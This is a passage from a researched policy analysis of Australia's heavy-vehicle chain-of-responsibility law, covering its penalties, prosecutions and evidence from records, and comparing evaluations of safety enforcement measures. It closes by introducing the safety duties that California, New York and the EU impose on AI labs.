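A breach of the primary duty falls into one of three categories, depending on the risk it created and whether the person was reckless. The maximum penalties, in Australian dollars, come from NHVR's *Schedule of Infringement Penalties and Demerit Points* for the period from August 1, 2026.

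| Offence | What the prosecutor has to prove | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (26F) | A breach that recklessly exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury or illness | $436,850, five years in prison, or both | $4,230,550 |
| Category 2 (26G) | A breach that exposed someone to such a risk | $212,090 | $2,120,880 |
| Category 3 (26H) | A breach of the duty | $70,580 | $705,820 |
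| Prohibited request or contract (26E) | A request or contract that the person knew, or should have known, would lead to speeding or fatigue | $28,230 | $141,150 |

Executives who fail in their due diligence face the individual maximum for the relevant category. The schedule gives only one figure for section 26E, so the company figure in the table comes from section 596 of the HVNL, which lets a court fine a company up to five times the individual maximum if the offence has no separate maximum for companies. Courts do fine companies more than the individual maximum. In March 2026, a court in Lithgow, New South Wales, fined a company $60,000 for one seriously overloaded axle, when an individual would have faced at most about $23,000.

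The maximum fine under section 26E doubled on August 1, 2026, when amendments passed in 2025 took effect. In July, NHVR's *Schedule of Infringement Penalties and Demerit Points* listed it as $14,120. The maximum for driving while fatigued rose more, from $8,480 to $28,230. Someone who drives while fatigued to meet an impossible deadline now faces the same maximum fine as the customer who set it, and also gets three demerit points towards losing their licence.

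Even after the increase, the maximum fine for a company under 26E is a fifteenth of the Category 2 maximum. NHVR notes that a party in the chain who breaks 26E has probably also breached the primary duty. A prosecutor who can prove that a consignor demanded an impossible delivery time therefore has good reason to charge the more serious offence. 26E is the main option against people outside the chain, such as the workshop manager.

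### Similar rules in Europe and the United States

EU Regulation 561/2006 limits how long lorry drivers can drive and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. Article 10(4) requires transport companies, consignors, freight forwarders and others to ensure that the schedules in their contracts fit within those limits. An inspector can compare the agreed time with the driving rules without asking what the customer should have known. But the article covers schedules in contracts, so it may not apply to a customer who phones later to hurry the driver. Each member state sets its own penalties.

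The US driver coercion rule, in force since January 2016, forbids transport companies, shippers, receivers and brokers from threatening drivers with loss of work to make them break safety rules. The driver first has to object that the trip would break a rule, and then has 90 days to complain to the federal regulator. The Brisbane bonus would probably not count as coercion, because it contains no threat. Because drivers must object first, the rule also gives the least protection to those who are too worried about losing work to do so.

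The Australian rule is the broadest of the three because it covers informal requests as well as contracts and requires neither a threat nor an objection. A broad rule can still be hard to enforce, and the cases show that Australian prosecutors have seldom used this one against customers.

### The Eastern Freeway prosecutions

On April 22, 2020, a lorry left its lane on Melbourne's Eastern Freeway and killed four police officers who had stopped a speeding Porsche. The lorry's driver, Mohinder Singh, had taken methamphetamine. Woods reports in *Eastern Freeway crash trucking boss Simiona Tuteru walks free on community order* that Singh had arrived at the depot after a sleepless night and asked his supervisor, who was also a church pastor, to break a witch's curse on him. The supervisor let him drive. Singh is serving a sentence of 18 years and six months.

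Investigators then reviewed seven months of work at his employer, Connect Logistics. NHVR's *Case learnings* (2023) reports that more than 800 of about 1,900 shifts had at least one fatigue breach. A supervisor had checked and signed off over 500 of those shifts. The company had identified only 22 breaches and had issued no formal reports to drivers about them. Senior managers had approved false timesheets that used other employees' names to hide the breaches.

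Connect's prime contractor, the company that had engaged it, had also sent it critical reports about repeated fatigue breaches. In this case a company higher up the chain was trying to get the rules followed, though it evidently did not succeed in time.

The court found that Connect had not put its policies into practice when it hired and trained drivers, tested them for drugs, or recorded their hours. Yet the law firm Holding Redlich's *Landmark CoR prosecutions* (2024) describes a company with a comprehensive safety manual, help from outside experts, and accreditation in every part of the national scheme, including fatigue. Connect had also complied with external audits and followed most of the auditors' recommendations.

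The manual then helped convict a manager. Magistrate Reiss, whom Best Lawyers quotes, reasoned that senior managers can clearly follow and enforce their own company's procedures, so knowingly ignoring them could hardly count as a reasonable excuse. A company without a manual might have argued that the precautions were impractical, but Connect had already written them down.

| Defendant | Outcome |
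|---|---|
| Connect Logistics | $2.31 million fine; 12-month ban on transport work |
| Managing director | $22,500 fine; order to take further training |
| Another executive | $70,000 fine; $60,000 in legal costs |
| National operations manager | Three years in prison, with at least 12 months to serve; $123,000 in legal costs |
| Singh's supervisor | Three-year community corrections order |

The managing director's case shows that due diligence requires executives to check what they are told. He knew about breaches but thought his company had resolved them, according to AAP's *Trucking firm fined $2m following four police deaths*. The magistrate found that he had only accepted the word of somebody who was part of the problem. He should have asked for a sample of the timesheets, for example. Even so, his fine was less than 1% of the company's and less than a third of the other executive's.

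Before this case, lawyers had generally assumed that the "operator" of a lorry was a business or an owner-driver. The court held that an employee who directs how the lorry is used could also be an operator. The operations manager and the supervisor therefore had primary duties of their own, so a manager who assigns tired drivers can be held responsible along with the company.

The operations manager may not have served his full three-year term. He got bail the day after he was sentenced and appealed against both his conviction and his sentence, with a hearing due in March 2024. AutoExec's *Twist for trucking boss jailed over deadly Eastern Freeway crash* (2024) reports the appeal but not its result. Connect may not have been able to pay its fine, as Shepparton News called the company "now defunct" at the time. In a 2022 South Australian case, the court set fines of $217,000 for a company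 in liquidation, then reduced them to zero because the company couldn't pay.

The causes given in the published findings are fatigue, drugs and poor checks, with no mention of a customer's delivery time. A heavy workload may be why so many shifts exceeded the legal hours, but that explanation was not tested in any of the prosecutions.

### Fines without a crash

In December 2022 the New South Wales Supreme Court dealt with charges against a company that ran 32 vehicles on long-distance routes, its managing director, George De Paoli, and a scheduler, Jonathan De Paoli. None of the company's vehicles had been in an accident during the 22 months the charges covered. But the company had not trained its drivers properly in managing fatigue or kept adequate systems to control their speed and hours. The schedulers had not allowed for delays, asked drivers about second jobs, or used GPS to calculate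 their working hours.

NHVR appealed against a lower court's sentences, which it considered too light. The Supreme Court judge agreed that they were "manifestly inadequate" and found that the magistrate had wrongly emphasised the lack of accidents instead of assessing the risk. NHVR's *Transport company and schedulers fined $210,000 in NSW Supreme Court* (2022) reports the new fines, $180,000 for the company and $15,000 for each of the two schedulers. The company's fine was still only about a tenth of the maximum. The judge also held that teaching drivers to fill in a logbook isn't enough. They need to know how to manage fatigue, and the company has to check that they do.

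In July 2023, a court imposed a much larger fine of $1.2 million on a Queensland company, also in a case without a crash. Over five weeks, eight of the company's drivers had committed 193 fatigue breaches, 83 of them in the most serious class. Their worksheets plainly showed the excess hours. Company officers had altered at least 31 of the 40 weekly worksheets, which proved that the officers had seen them.

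The company paid its drivers by the hour, so they earned more by driving longer. NHVR warns about pay per kilometre because it rewards speed, but this case shows that hourly pay can also encourage unsafe driving. The court expected the company to watch drivers' hours more closely because it paid them by the hour.

The size of a fine depends only loosely on the harm or the number of breaches. The table compares the two cases and Connect's with two others, one of which comes from NHVR's *Transport company prosecuted following a fatal collision* (2024).

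| Company | Breaches found | Anyone hurt | Category | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Logistics, 2023 | In over 800 shifts in seven months | Four police officers killed | 1 | $2,310,000 |
| Queensland company, 2023 | 193 in five weeks | No | 3 | $1,200,000 |
| De Paoli company, 2022 | No total given | No | 2 | $180,000 |
| New South Wales company, 2023 | 543 in about five weeks | No | 3 | $65,000 |
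| Victorian company, 2024 | 202 in two months | A two-year-old killed, several people seriously injured | 2 | $45,000 |

The number of charges explains some of the differences between the fines. Prosecutors brought 37 charges against the Queensland company and one against the New South Wales company. The Queensland fine was about $32,400 per charge, half the New South Wales fine. Courts also reduce fines for guilty pleas and consider earlier offences and what a company can afford. The Victorian company's fine was under 3% of the maximum even though a child had died. An executive who read only these results would have trouble predicting the fine for a breach.

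Courts can also impose large fines over driver fatigue under general workplace safety law. WorkSafe Victoria's *Company and director fined $1.43 million after fatigued driver's fatal crash* (2025) reports that a logistics company and its sole director pleaded guilty after a delivery driver died. A county court fined the company $1.35 million, mostly for recklessly placing someone in danger of serious injury, and the director $80,000. A conviction under either law shows that a court will enforce the duty, but not that the duty has reduced crashes.

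### Schedules and missing drivers

Few of the cases are directly about a schedule. The clearest, in August 2020, involved a small Queensland company whose lorries ran well over 1,000 kilometres between Wagga Wagga and Brisbane. The company had not planned trips that allowed its two main drivers to follow the work and rest rules. In about a month, one driver broke the rules 22 times and the other 14. The court fined the company $60,000. By then it had moved its premises to shorten the journey and had begun requiring drivers to change over on the way.

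A case from Victoria shows how pressure can arise without an unrealistic timetable. A man arrived at 9:30 p.m. for a job interview that included a ride-along with a supervisor. Another driver then called in sick. At 4 a.m. the supervisor let the applicant drive a lorry full of live chickens by himself, though the company had asked him few questions and he had slept for only about two hours in the cab. He rolled the lorry three and a half hours later and tested positive for methamphetamine.

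In September 2023 the court fined the company $35,000 and the supervisor $6,500. It considered the company more to blame because it had operated since the 1970s without proper procedures and had let an applicant drive before. There is no mention in the sentencing record of anyone telling the supervisor to deliver the chickens on time. He had a load to move and was one driver short, and the company had not trained him to assess whether a replacement was fit to drive.

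### Who the prosecutors charge

NHVR's *Primary Duty Matters* lists sentences imposed from August 2020 to November 2023. It covers 19 matters and 24 defendants (12 companies and 12 individuals). It leaves out the Eastern Freeway cases.

| Role | Defendants |
|---|---|
| Operator only | 10 |
| Operator and also scheduler or employer | 4 |
| Scheduler only | 3 |
| Executive only | 3 |
| Employer only | 2 |
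| Scheduler and executive | 1 |
| Consignor | 1 |
| Any other role in the chain, such as receiver or loader | 0 |

NHVR lists one of the three executives, an owner, as an operator, but prosecutors charged that person with failing to exercise due diligence. Another executive avoided a conviction by agreeing not to work in transport for 12 months.

Fourteen of the 19 matters concerned fatigue, working hours or fitness to drive. The other five concerned loading, maintenance or, in one case, a tow-truck operator whose mistakes killed another driver. In 15 matters the sentencing record contains no mention of injury, so the courts evidently accept that they can punish a risk before it leads to harm.

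Schedulers tend to receive small fines. Three Tasmanian cases from 2023, which appear to come from one investigation, involved drivers who had broken the fatigue rules over about three months. The court fined the company $80,000, a director who also worked as a scheduler $8,000, and another scheduler $1,500 without a conviction. It also banned the director from scheduling until they had completed training.

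The only consignor was a company whose shipping container of 26 tonnes of plywood tipped over in November 2019, along with the lorry carrying it. The company had not told its overseas suppliers how to secure such a load, asked for photographs of it, or told the driver how the suppliers had packed it. It had also ignored its own chain-of-responsibility policy. The court fined it $75,000 in April 2023. The case shows that a customer can be held liable even if it never touches the lorry, but it concerned how the goods were packed rather than the delivery deadline.

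Later cases also involve companies outside the transport trade. NHVR (2025) reports a $42,000 fine for the director of a concrete manufacturer after one of its drivers died in a lorry with badly defective brakes. But that company ran its own lorries, so it was an operator as well as a manufacturer.

### No known conviction over a delivery time

None of these cases led to a conviction under section 26E, or to a customer being convicted for demanding an impossible delivery time. Such convictions could be missing from the sentencing table, which covers only the primary duty and stops in 2023. NHVR's *Court outcomes* includes other offences. It lists none under section 26E in New South Wales from March to early August 2026, but those entries cover only one state and five months.

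Customers may be missing from the cases because investigators usually start with a lorry. Police stop a driver or attend a crash and look at the work diary, which is evidence against the driver. They then ask the employer for more records, including rosters, which are evidence against the scheduler. To convict a customer, prosecutors also need the contract, booking or phone call that set the arrival time, and must show that the customer should have known a driver couldn't meet it. The customer could reply that the transport company accepted the job and could have sent two drivers.

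That reply will sometimes be true. An operator may promise an impossible delivery time to win a contract, or give a reasonable job to a driver who is already tired. It would then be wrong to blame the customer just for wanting the goods early. There is too little evidence to tell whether customers rarely cause these offences or are just rarely held responsible for them.

The low maximum penalty under 26E is another possible reason. Until August 2026 a company faced at most $70,600, and an investigator who had already found hundreds of breaches in a transport company's records could seek far larger penalties by charging that company. It is too early to tell whether doubling the maximum will change this.

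### How records prove a case

A work diary is a driver's own account of when they worked and rested. A driver who has worked too long has a reason to falsify it, so investigators compare it with records kept for other purposes. For example, a diary might show a driver asleep in Goulburn from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. when GPS puts the lorry 200 kilometres away at 2 a.m. A fuel receipt from that second location, timed at 2:10 a.m., would make it hard for the driver to blame a faulty GPS unit.

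A driver who drove for 15 hours may write 12 in the diary but will want pay for all 15, so pay records can reveal a false diary entry. The HVNL requires employers to keep rosters, trip schedules, pay records and copies of diary pages, generally for three years. An investigator can use these records to check whether a planned trip was possible. If the roster allowed 12 hours for a trip that takes 14 with rest, the problem began with the scheduler.

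Investigators who closely checked the records of the New South Wales company in the fines table found 406 speeding offences, 93 false or misleading records and 44 breaches of the work and rest rules, all by four drivers. They would probably have missed most of the speeding if they'd had only the diaries, since drivers don't write down their speed.

Other records prove what managers knew. Connect's supervisor had signed off shifts that broke the rules, and its prime contractor had warned the company in writing. In the Queensland case, the alterations to worksheets were more damaging than the hours, because they meant the company could not claim to have overlooked the 193 breaches. Its officers had edited, and so must have read, most of the pages that showed them.

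A company can't defend itself by showing that it held the data if nobody checked it. In the De Paoli case, the schedulers' failure to use GPS to work out driving hours was part of the offence. Courts can also order companies to collect better data. The Tasmanian company had to fit tracking equipment and electronic work diaries to all its lorries and send the diary pages to the NHVR.

Court-ordered changes can cost much more than the fine. In April 2026 a court suspended an $8,800 fine for an overloaded lorry and instead ordered a year of supervised changes, including weighbridges and on-board scales, at an estimated cost of $636,000.

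### Companies that withhold or destroy records

Cameras can expose an impossible trip even without the company's help, but they often can't show who was driving. New South Wales's roadside camera network, Safe-T-Cam, records when a lorry passes each site. In June 2025 the cameras recorded a lorry at Albury and Tweed Heads, roughly 1,350 kilometres apart by road, within 16 hours and 14 minutes. A single driver on standard hours may work only 12 hours in any 24, and so would have had to average over 110 km/h, faster than a heavy vehicle is allowed to go.

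Two drivers taking turns might have made the trip lawfully, and the work diaries would show whether they did. The NHVR asked the owner for the driver's name and diary pages in July, August and November, and got no reply. In April 2026 a court fined the company $16,000 for failing to produce them.

Courts in New South Wales imposed fines in six such cases between April and July 2026:

| Date of order | Fine | Other details |
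|---|---|---|
| April 13 | $16,000 | No reply to three requests |
| May 4 | $16,000 | Ten earlier penalty notices for the same kind of offence; registration suspended |
| June 1 | $18,000 | Two offences |
| June 1 | $16,000 | A $2,500 fine for the same offence three months earlier |
| June 1 | $10,000 | No reply |
| July 27 | $20,000 | A long history of ignoring NHVR's requests |

A company gains from hiding its diary only if the diary shows breaches. If they are serious, the company may decide that a $16,000 fine is cheaper than handing over evidence that could support a Category 2 charge, which carries a maximum penalty above $2.1 million. In the July case, the magistrate complained that nothing had worked with the company, which ran 12 heavy vehicles. Suspending a lorry's registration is probably a stronger penalty than a fine, because the company can't earn money from the lorry while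 it is off the road.

After a crash, police asked a South Australian company for its records, and the company destroyed them in a bath of weed killer. Investigators still found that it had mostly ignored its own fatigue policies and had failed to check its drivers' diaries between January and May 2019. In October 2022 a court fined the company $84,000 and its owner $14,000, and banned the owner from transport work for a year. Both had pleaded guilty early, so the court could convict them without the destroyed records, but nobody can now establish how many breaches those records showed.

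## Which duties, penalties and records change behaviour

Convictions alone can't show whether other companies changed their schedules afterwards. To find out, researchers have to compare companies that a rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. Nobody appears to have published such a study of Australia's chain-of-responsibility duties. Researchers have tested electronic records, inspections, publicity and prison terms in other settings, and the harshest measures did not work best.

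### Evaluations of the Australian law

The closest thing to an evaluation of Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law (HVNL) is *National Transport Regulatory Reform* (2020), by the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body. It found that heavy vehicles had become safer by most measures since 2011, when governments agreed to create a national law. But the commission could not separate the law's effect from the effects of safer technology and better roads, which it thought explained most of the improvement.

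The commission also could not yet judge the primary duty, which took its present form in October 2018, because it had little more than a year of crashes to look at. If 180 people a year die in crashes involving articulated lorries, chance typically moves the total by about 13 in either direction. A duty that cut deaths by 10% would save 18 lives a year, and a researcher with a single year's figures could easily mistake that drop for chance.

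Western Australia and the Northern Territory never joined the national scheme, so a researcher could compare them with the rest of Australia. The comparison would be rough, because both places have long, remote roads and Western Australia has its own chain-of-responsibility rules.

The National Transport Commission, which advises governments on transport law, has also reviewed the Heavy Vehicle National Law. *Heavy Vehicle Nation Law Review co-ordination* describes the review as a search for ways to make the law safer, simpler and more flexible. The review ended in May 2021, when ministers approved the drafting of an updated law.

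### Electronic logs in the United States

Records helped to convict Australian companies, and the United States has tested on a large scale whether better records also make roads safer. On December 18, 2017, it began requiring nearly all lorry drivers to record their hours on an electronic logging device, which is harder to falsify than a paper log. The Department of Transportation had estimated that such a rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

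*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) uses data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded lorry crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. It compares small carriers with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier, so the new rule changed little for them. If crashes fell at small carriers but not at these eight, the devices would be a likely reason.

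Drivers did follow the rules on hours more closely. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of owner-drivers with a single lorry. This fell to 8.0% in the first months and to 6.0% after April 1, 2018, when enforcement became strict. But crashes did not fall with the violations. MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, which Scott and colleagues wrote themselves, gives the changes in weekly averages between roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018:

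| | Carriers with one lorry | Carriers with two to six | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving violations | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes | Up 11.6% | Up by roughly as much | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

These are raw counts. The university's summary of the published paper gives a smaller rise in unsafe driving for one-lorry carriers, 26%, presumably because the paper adjusts for other changes. Even after also accounting for freight volume and the number of registered carriers, Scott and colleagues found no drop in crashes at small carriers compared with large ones, and some evidence of an increase.

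This is probably because the log limited the driver's hours but did not change his pay or the customer's delivery time. Most of these drivers are paid by how much they deliver. Suppose a driver starts his day with a short trip to a warehouse to pick up a load for a customer 600 miles away. US rules generally let him drive for 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work. If the warehouse loads his truck in two hours, he has about 12 hours left for a trip that takes ten at 60 mph. If loading takes five hours, he has about nine left and would have to average 67 mph.

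With a paper log, a driver delayed at a warehouse could pretend that he had started work later and make the trip at his normal speed. An electronic log records his drive to the warehouse, so he has to speed or stop for the night and deliver the next day. The warehouse caused the delay, but the log doesn't make it load faster. Large carriers can often avoid the wait by leaving an empty trailer and collecting a full one, which small carriers can't afford to do.

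Scott and colleagues did not observe delivery times or individual drivers' decisions, so this is an inference, though it fits the pattern across carriers. They call the change "offense displacement", meaning that people replace a monitored violation with an unmonitored one. A rule that only required AI labs to log their testers' hours could have a similar result. If the launch date stayed fixed, testers could record the required hours but save time by running easier tests.

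In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan of the data firm Vigillo disputed the finding on speeding, but not the results on crashes. He said speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. Bryan compared the eight months before April 1, 2018, with the eight months after it, but the mandate already applied for more than three months of his "before" period. His figures also mixed large carriers with small ones, so speeding could have fallen in the industry as a whole while owner-drivers sped more.

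The result on crashes is also less certain than the result on hours. The data end less than nine months after the mandate began, and eight large companies are an imperfect comparison for thousands of small ones. Drivers and customers may have adjusted since then, for instance by agreeing on later deliveries.

### Random inspections

Studies of workplace inspections have a problem much like that of studies of late drug reviews. Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. Injuries there may fall afterwards only because the bad year was unusual, and a simple comparison would credit the inspection for the drop.

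California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

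This is the best evidence for any measure discussed here, because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random. The 9% fall in recorded injuries is modest, but it came from ordinary inspections rather than prosecutions. Inspections could also make employers record injuries more carefully, in which case the recorded fall would understate some of the benefit.

The study doesn't show that inspections relieve pressure from outside the workplace. Inspectors can see a missing guard on a machine, but they are much less likely to see an email in which a customer asks for delivery a week early, unless the law lets them request it and they know to do so.

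### Publicity and financial reports

Inspections can also influence workplaces the inspector never visits, if other employers hear about them. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations. It generally did this when the fine was at least $40,000, and it sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

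Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used OSHA's cutoff for publicising fines as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 probably resembles one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to issue a press release about the first. If workplaces near the first employer then improve more than those near the second, the press release is the likely cause. Johnson found that nearby workplaces broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

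Press releases can't replace inspections, because OSHA has to find a violation before it can publicise one. Their effect depends on who reads the news, since Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly wanted to avoid costly responses from their own workers. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might therefore reduce the effect, and Johnson suggests studying whether social media could take their place.

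Investors are another possible audience for safety records. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mine owners that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the rule only put them where investors would see them.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the commission. *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* (Woody) gives the results from 151 mine owners. Inspectors issued about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity fell too, though an earlier version of the paper by Christensen and colleagues calls the evidence for this "suggestive".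 Still, a fall is what one would expect if managers had been taking risks to raise output and then took fewer.

Investors also reacted to the disclosures. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, on the same rule, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an order to deal with an imminent danger. For a company worth $5 billion, that is about $20 million.

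This result matters for deadlines because executives who sign financial reports also set production targets. It is weaker evidence than the inspection result because nobody chose at random which mines had to disclose. In April 2010, an explosion at a listed company's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, and investors and regulators might have watched listed mine owners more closely afterwards even without the new rule. Companies also report their own injuries, and a listed company that fears a fall in its share price has a reason to report fewer.

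### Paying for a safe schedule

Unlike these measures, minimum rates change what a customer pays for a delivery. A driver who earns enough at a legal speed has less reason to speed or skip rest, and transport companies can't undercut each other by paying drivers less than the minimum.

In a 2008 paper for Australia's National Transport Commission, Quinlan and Wright described a "severe crisis" in road freight and linked low pay to unsafe driving. Australia then tried to improve safety by regulating pay, creating the Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal in 2012 with the power to set minimum rates for employees and owner-drivers. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Road Safety Remuneration System in Australia*, Deighton-Smith explains why his 2014 review for a new government reached the opposite conclusion.

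The two sides disagreed about whether there was a crisis. Quinlan and Wright saw no significant change in deaths from crashes involving articulated lorries between the early 1990s and 2007, with 181 deaths in 1992 and 182 in 2007. Deighton-Smith objected that a trend line through all the years from 1986 to 2007 falls by 5.1 deaths a year. By his formula, 1992 was about 46 deaths below the line and 2007 about 32 above it, so comparing only those two years hides the trend.

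But his trend line starts six years before 1992. If most of the fall happened in those six years, both claims could be true. Deighton-Smith's better argument is the death rate per kilometre, which fell over 24 years by 76% for articulated lorries and 70% for all vehicles. That doesn't look like a crisis peculiar to freight, but it doesn't show whether higher pay would have saved more lives.

Studies of pay and crashes disagree as well. Deighton-Smith discusses three from the United States:

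- Belzer and colleagues (2002) found that crashes fell steadily as drivers' pay rose.
- Rodriguez and colleagues (2006) reanalysed the same data and found that crashes fell only up to a certain level of pay, then rose again.
- Nafukho and colleagues (2007) found a weak link and thought other factors mattered more.

Even a strong link between pay and safety could mean either that better pay lets drivers slow down or that companies that pay well hire safer drivers. In the second case, raising everyone's pay would mostly leave the same drivers on the road. Deighton-Smith found no sign that New South Wales, which had regulated rates for decades, had safer lorries than the rest of Australia.

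His review was largely a forecast, because the tribunal had not yet set any rates. PwC's *Review of the Road Safety Remuneration System 2016* (2016) looked at the tribunal's first two orders. Fully Loaded, a trucking publication, quotes its conclusion that abolition would bring "significant net benefit to the economy and community at large". Digital Finance Analytics republished an argument based on a different reading of the official reports, including an estimate taken from them that the orders would cut crashes by 28%. PwC's conclusion and the 28% estimate don't have to conflict, because a rule can prevent crashes and still cost more than a reviewer thinks it is worth.

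Neither forecast got a fair test, because the government abolished the system on April 21, 2016, long before anyone could measure its effect on crashes. The tribunal's minimum rates for owner-drivers had been due to start on April 4. Press reports described companies cancelling contracts with owner-drivers whose rates didn't comply, and many drivers the order was meant to protect joined protests against it.

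According to Fully Loaded, the 2014 review argued that Australia could rely on existing measures, including chain of responsibility. Deighton-Smith concluded that those measures had worked, partly because deaths had fallen while governments were introducing them. The Productivity Commission later declined to draw the same conclusion about the national law because it could not rule out other causes.

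South Korea kept minimum rates for longer. Liem and Baek's *Nowhere else in the world?* describes a system that ran from 2020 to 2022 and required carriers and other companies along the supply chain to comply with minimum pay standards. It covered owner-drivers who carried containers and cement. Drivers felt less pressure to cut costs during the system's first eight months than before it began, according to surveys reported in *Korean research shows Safe Rates works* by the ITF, the international federation of transport unions. The ITF reports that fatigue, speeding and overloading also declined.

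After the rates lapsed, 77% of drivers in a union survey said their working time had increased, and 78% reported more moments of falling asleep at the wheel, according to the ITF (2025). The direction of these answers is plausible, and it reversed when the policy did, which is better evidence than a single survey. But drivers knew their answers could affect their pay, and unions had campaigned for the system. The ITF recommends collecting better data over a longer period.

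Companies that pay for freight had the opposite interest. In Park Sunmi's *Mu-hyup "No OECD Country Forces Freight Transport Charges"*, the Korea International Trade Association objects that no other country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imposes binding freight rates nationally. This objection is about cost and custom, and doesn't show whether the rates made drivers safer. South Korea has since restored the rates for containers and cement.

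Australia has also returned to the idea. Since August 2024, its Fair Work Commission has been able to make orders covering a whole road transport contract chain, from the first customer to the driver. In 2025, the ITF described the new national system as just coming into effect, so it is too early for crash data. These orders could apply to whoever sets the delivery time, but a rule about rates alone would still let a customer pay the minimum and demand an impossible delivery time.

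### Prison terms for executives

South Korea also provides the best test of personal liability. Under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, an executive can go to prison if a worker dies because of lax safety measures. The alternative is a fine of over $800,000, according to KEI, a Washington institute that studies Korea. The law at first covered only employers with at least 50 staff and construction projects worth more than 5 billion won, about $3.5 million, which left smaller employers and projects as a comparison group.

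Park, Woo and Lee compared the two groups using national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths attributable to the law. Work-related disease declined in construction, but this is weak evidence that the law prevented disease. Many such diseases take years to develop, and testing several outcomes in several industries makes it more likely that one result will be significant by chance.

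The study covers only the law's first two years. Smaller employers knew the law would apply to them from 2024 and may have prepared early, which would make the difference between the groups smaller than the law's real effect.

Weak enforcement could explain the disappointing result as well. In August 2025 the research service of Korea's parliament reported on all 1,252 cases under the law. Asia Economy's *Director Lee* gives its findings:

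| Measure | Serious accident cases | Criminal cases generally |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 73% | Not given |
| Acquittal rate | 10.7% | 3.1% |
| Rate of suspended sentences | 85.7% | 36.5% |
| Average fine | 72.8 million won, about $50,000 | Not given |

An executive who saw these figures would not expect to go to prison soon, or at all. The Korean experience is therefore evidence about a severe law enforced through slow cases and mild sentences. Quick and certain punishment might work better, but the data can't show this.

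The research service did find a significant fall in deaths at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees. The law did not cover most of these workplaces until 2024, so the fall could be an early effect of extending it or have another cause.

Liability can also lead a company to protect its executives instead of its workers. Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a person who complains that everyone is looking for ways to avoid responsibility after an accident. Connect Logistics, the Australian company whose driver killed four police officers, also had many safety documents. A duty to keep records works better if an outsider checks whether the records match what people do.

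According to the Korea Times (2025), cost-cutting, long hours and a "hurry-up" culture still lead managers on building sites to treat safety rules as negotiable, and there are too few inspectors for the many small workplaces. Kim Sung-hee of Korea University told the newspaper that "tougher penalties alone" could not bring the practical changes needed without investment in equipment and staff.

Workplace deaths in South Korea rose in the first nine months of 2025 and fell in early 2026. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) counts 457 deaths in those nine months, 14 more than a year earlier. Asia Economy's *Did the 'War on Industrial Accidents' Work?* (2026) reports 113 deaths in the first quarter of 2026, down from 137 a year earlier, although deaths in manufacturing rose sharply. The drop of 24 is only about one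 and a half times the difference that chance would typically produce between two such quarters.

Financial News (2026) reports that deaths in construction have been falling since the law and a government campaign of site inspections began. It is hard to tell which of the two helped, and a slowdown in building would also reduce deaths. The Californian experiment gives some reason to credit the inspections.

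### How the measures compare

The table ranks the measures by how well researchers have tested them, whether or not they worked.

| Measure | Strength of evidence | Result | Does it reach the person who sets the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspections | Strong: chance decided who got one | 9% fewer injuries | Only if that person runs the workplace |
| Press releases about violations | Strong: similar employers on either side of a cutoff | Better compliance and fewer injuries at other workplaces | Partly: employers, but seldom their customers |
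| Safety records in financial reports | Fairly strong: a comparison group, but not a random one | About 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries | Yes: executives and investors |
| Electronic logs | Fairly strong on hours, weaker on crashes | Fewer hours violations, no clear fall in crashes | No: the driver |
| Prison terms for executives | Moderate: a comparison group, but only two years of data | No significant fall in injuries or deaths | Yes for executives, but weak enforcement |
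| Minimum rates across a contract chain | Weak: driver surveys and forecasts | Drivers report less fatigue and speeding | Yes: customers, though mainly on price |
| Chain-of-responsibility duties in the HVNL | Very weak: no study separates their effect | Unknown | Yes in law, but prosecutors rarely charge customers |

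## Duties and records that now bind AI labs

California and the European Union require AI labs to write safety rules, follow them and report on each model. New York will require much the same from January 2027, and the US government has a voluntary arrangement for seeing new models early. None of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe sets how long a lab must test a model before launch, or holds a customer responsible for an unsafe delivery date.

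### What each regime requires

The table compares four sets of rules. The text of California's SB 53 is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, and the text of New York's law is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The EU column combines the AI Act with a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply with it. The last column covers President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, as described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

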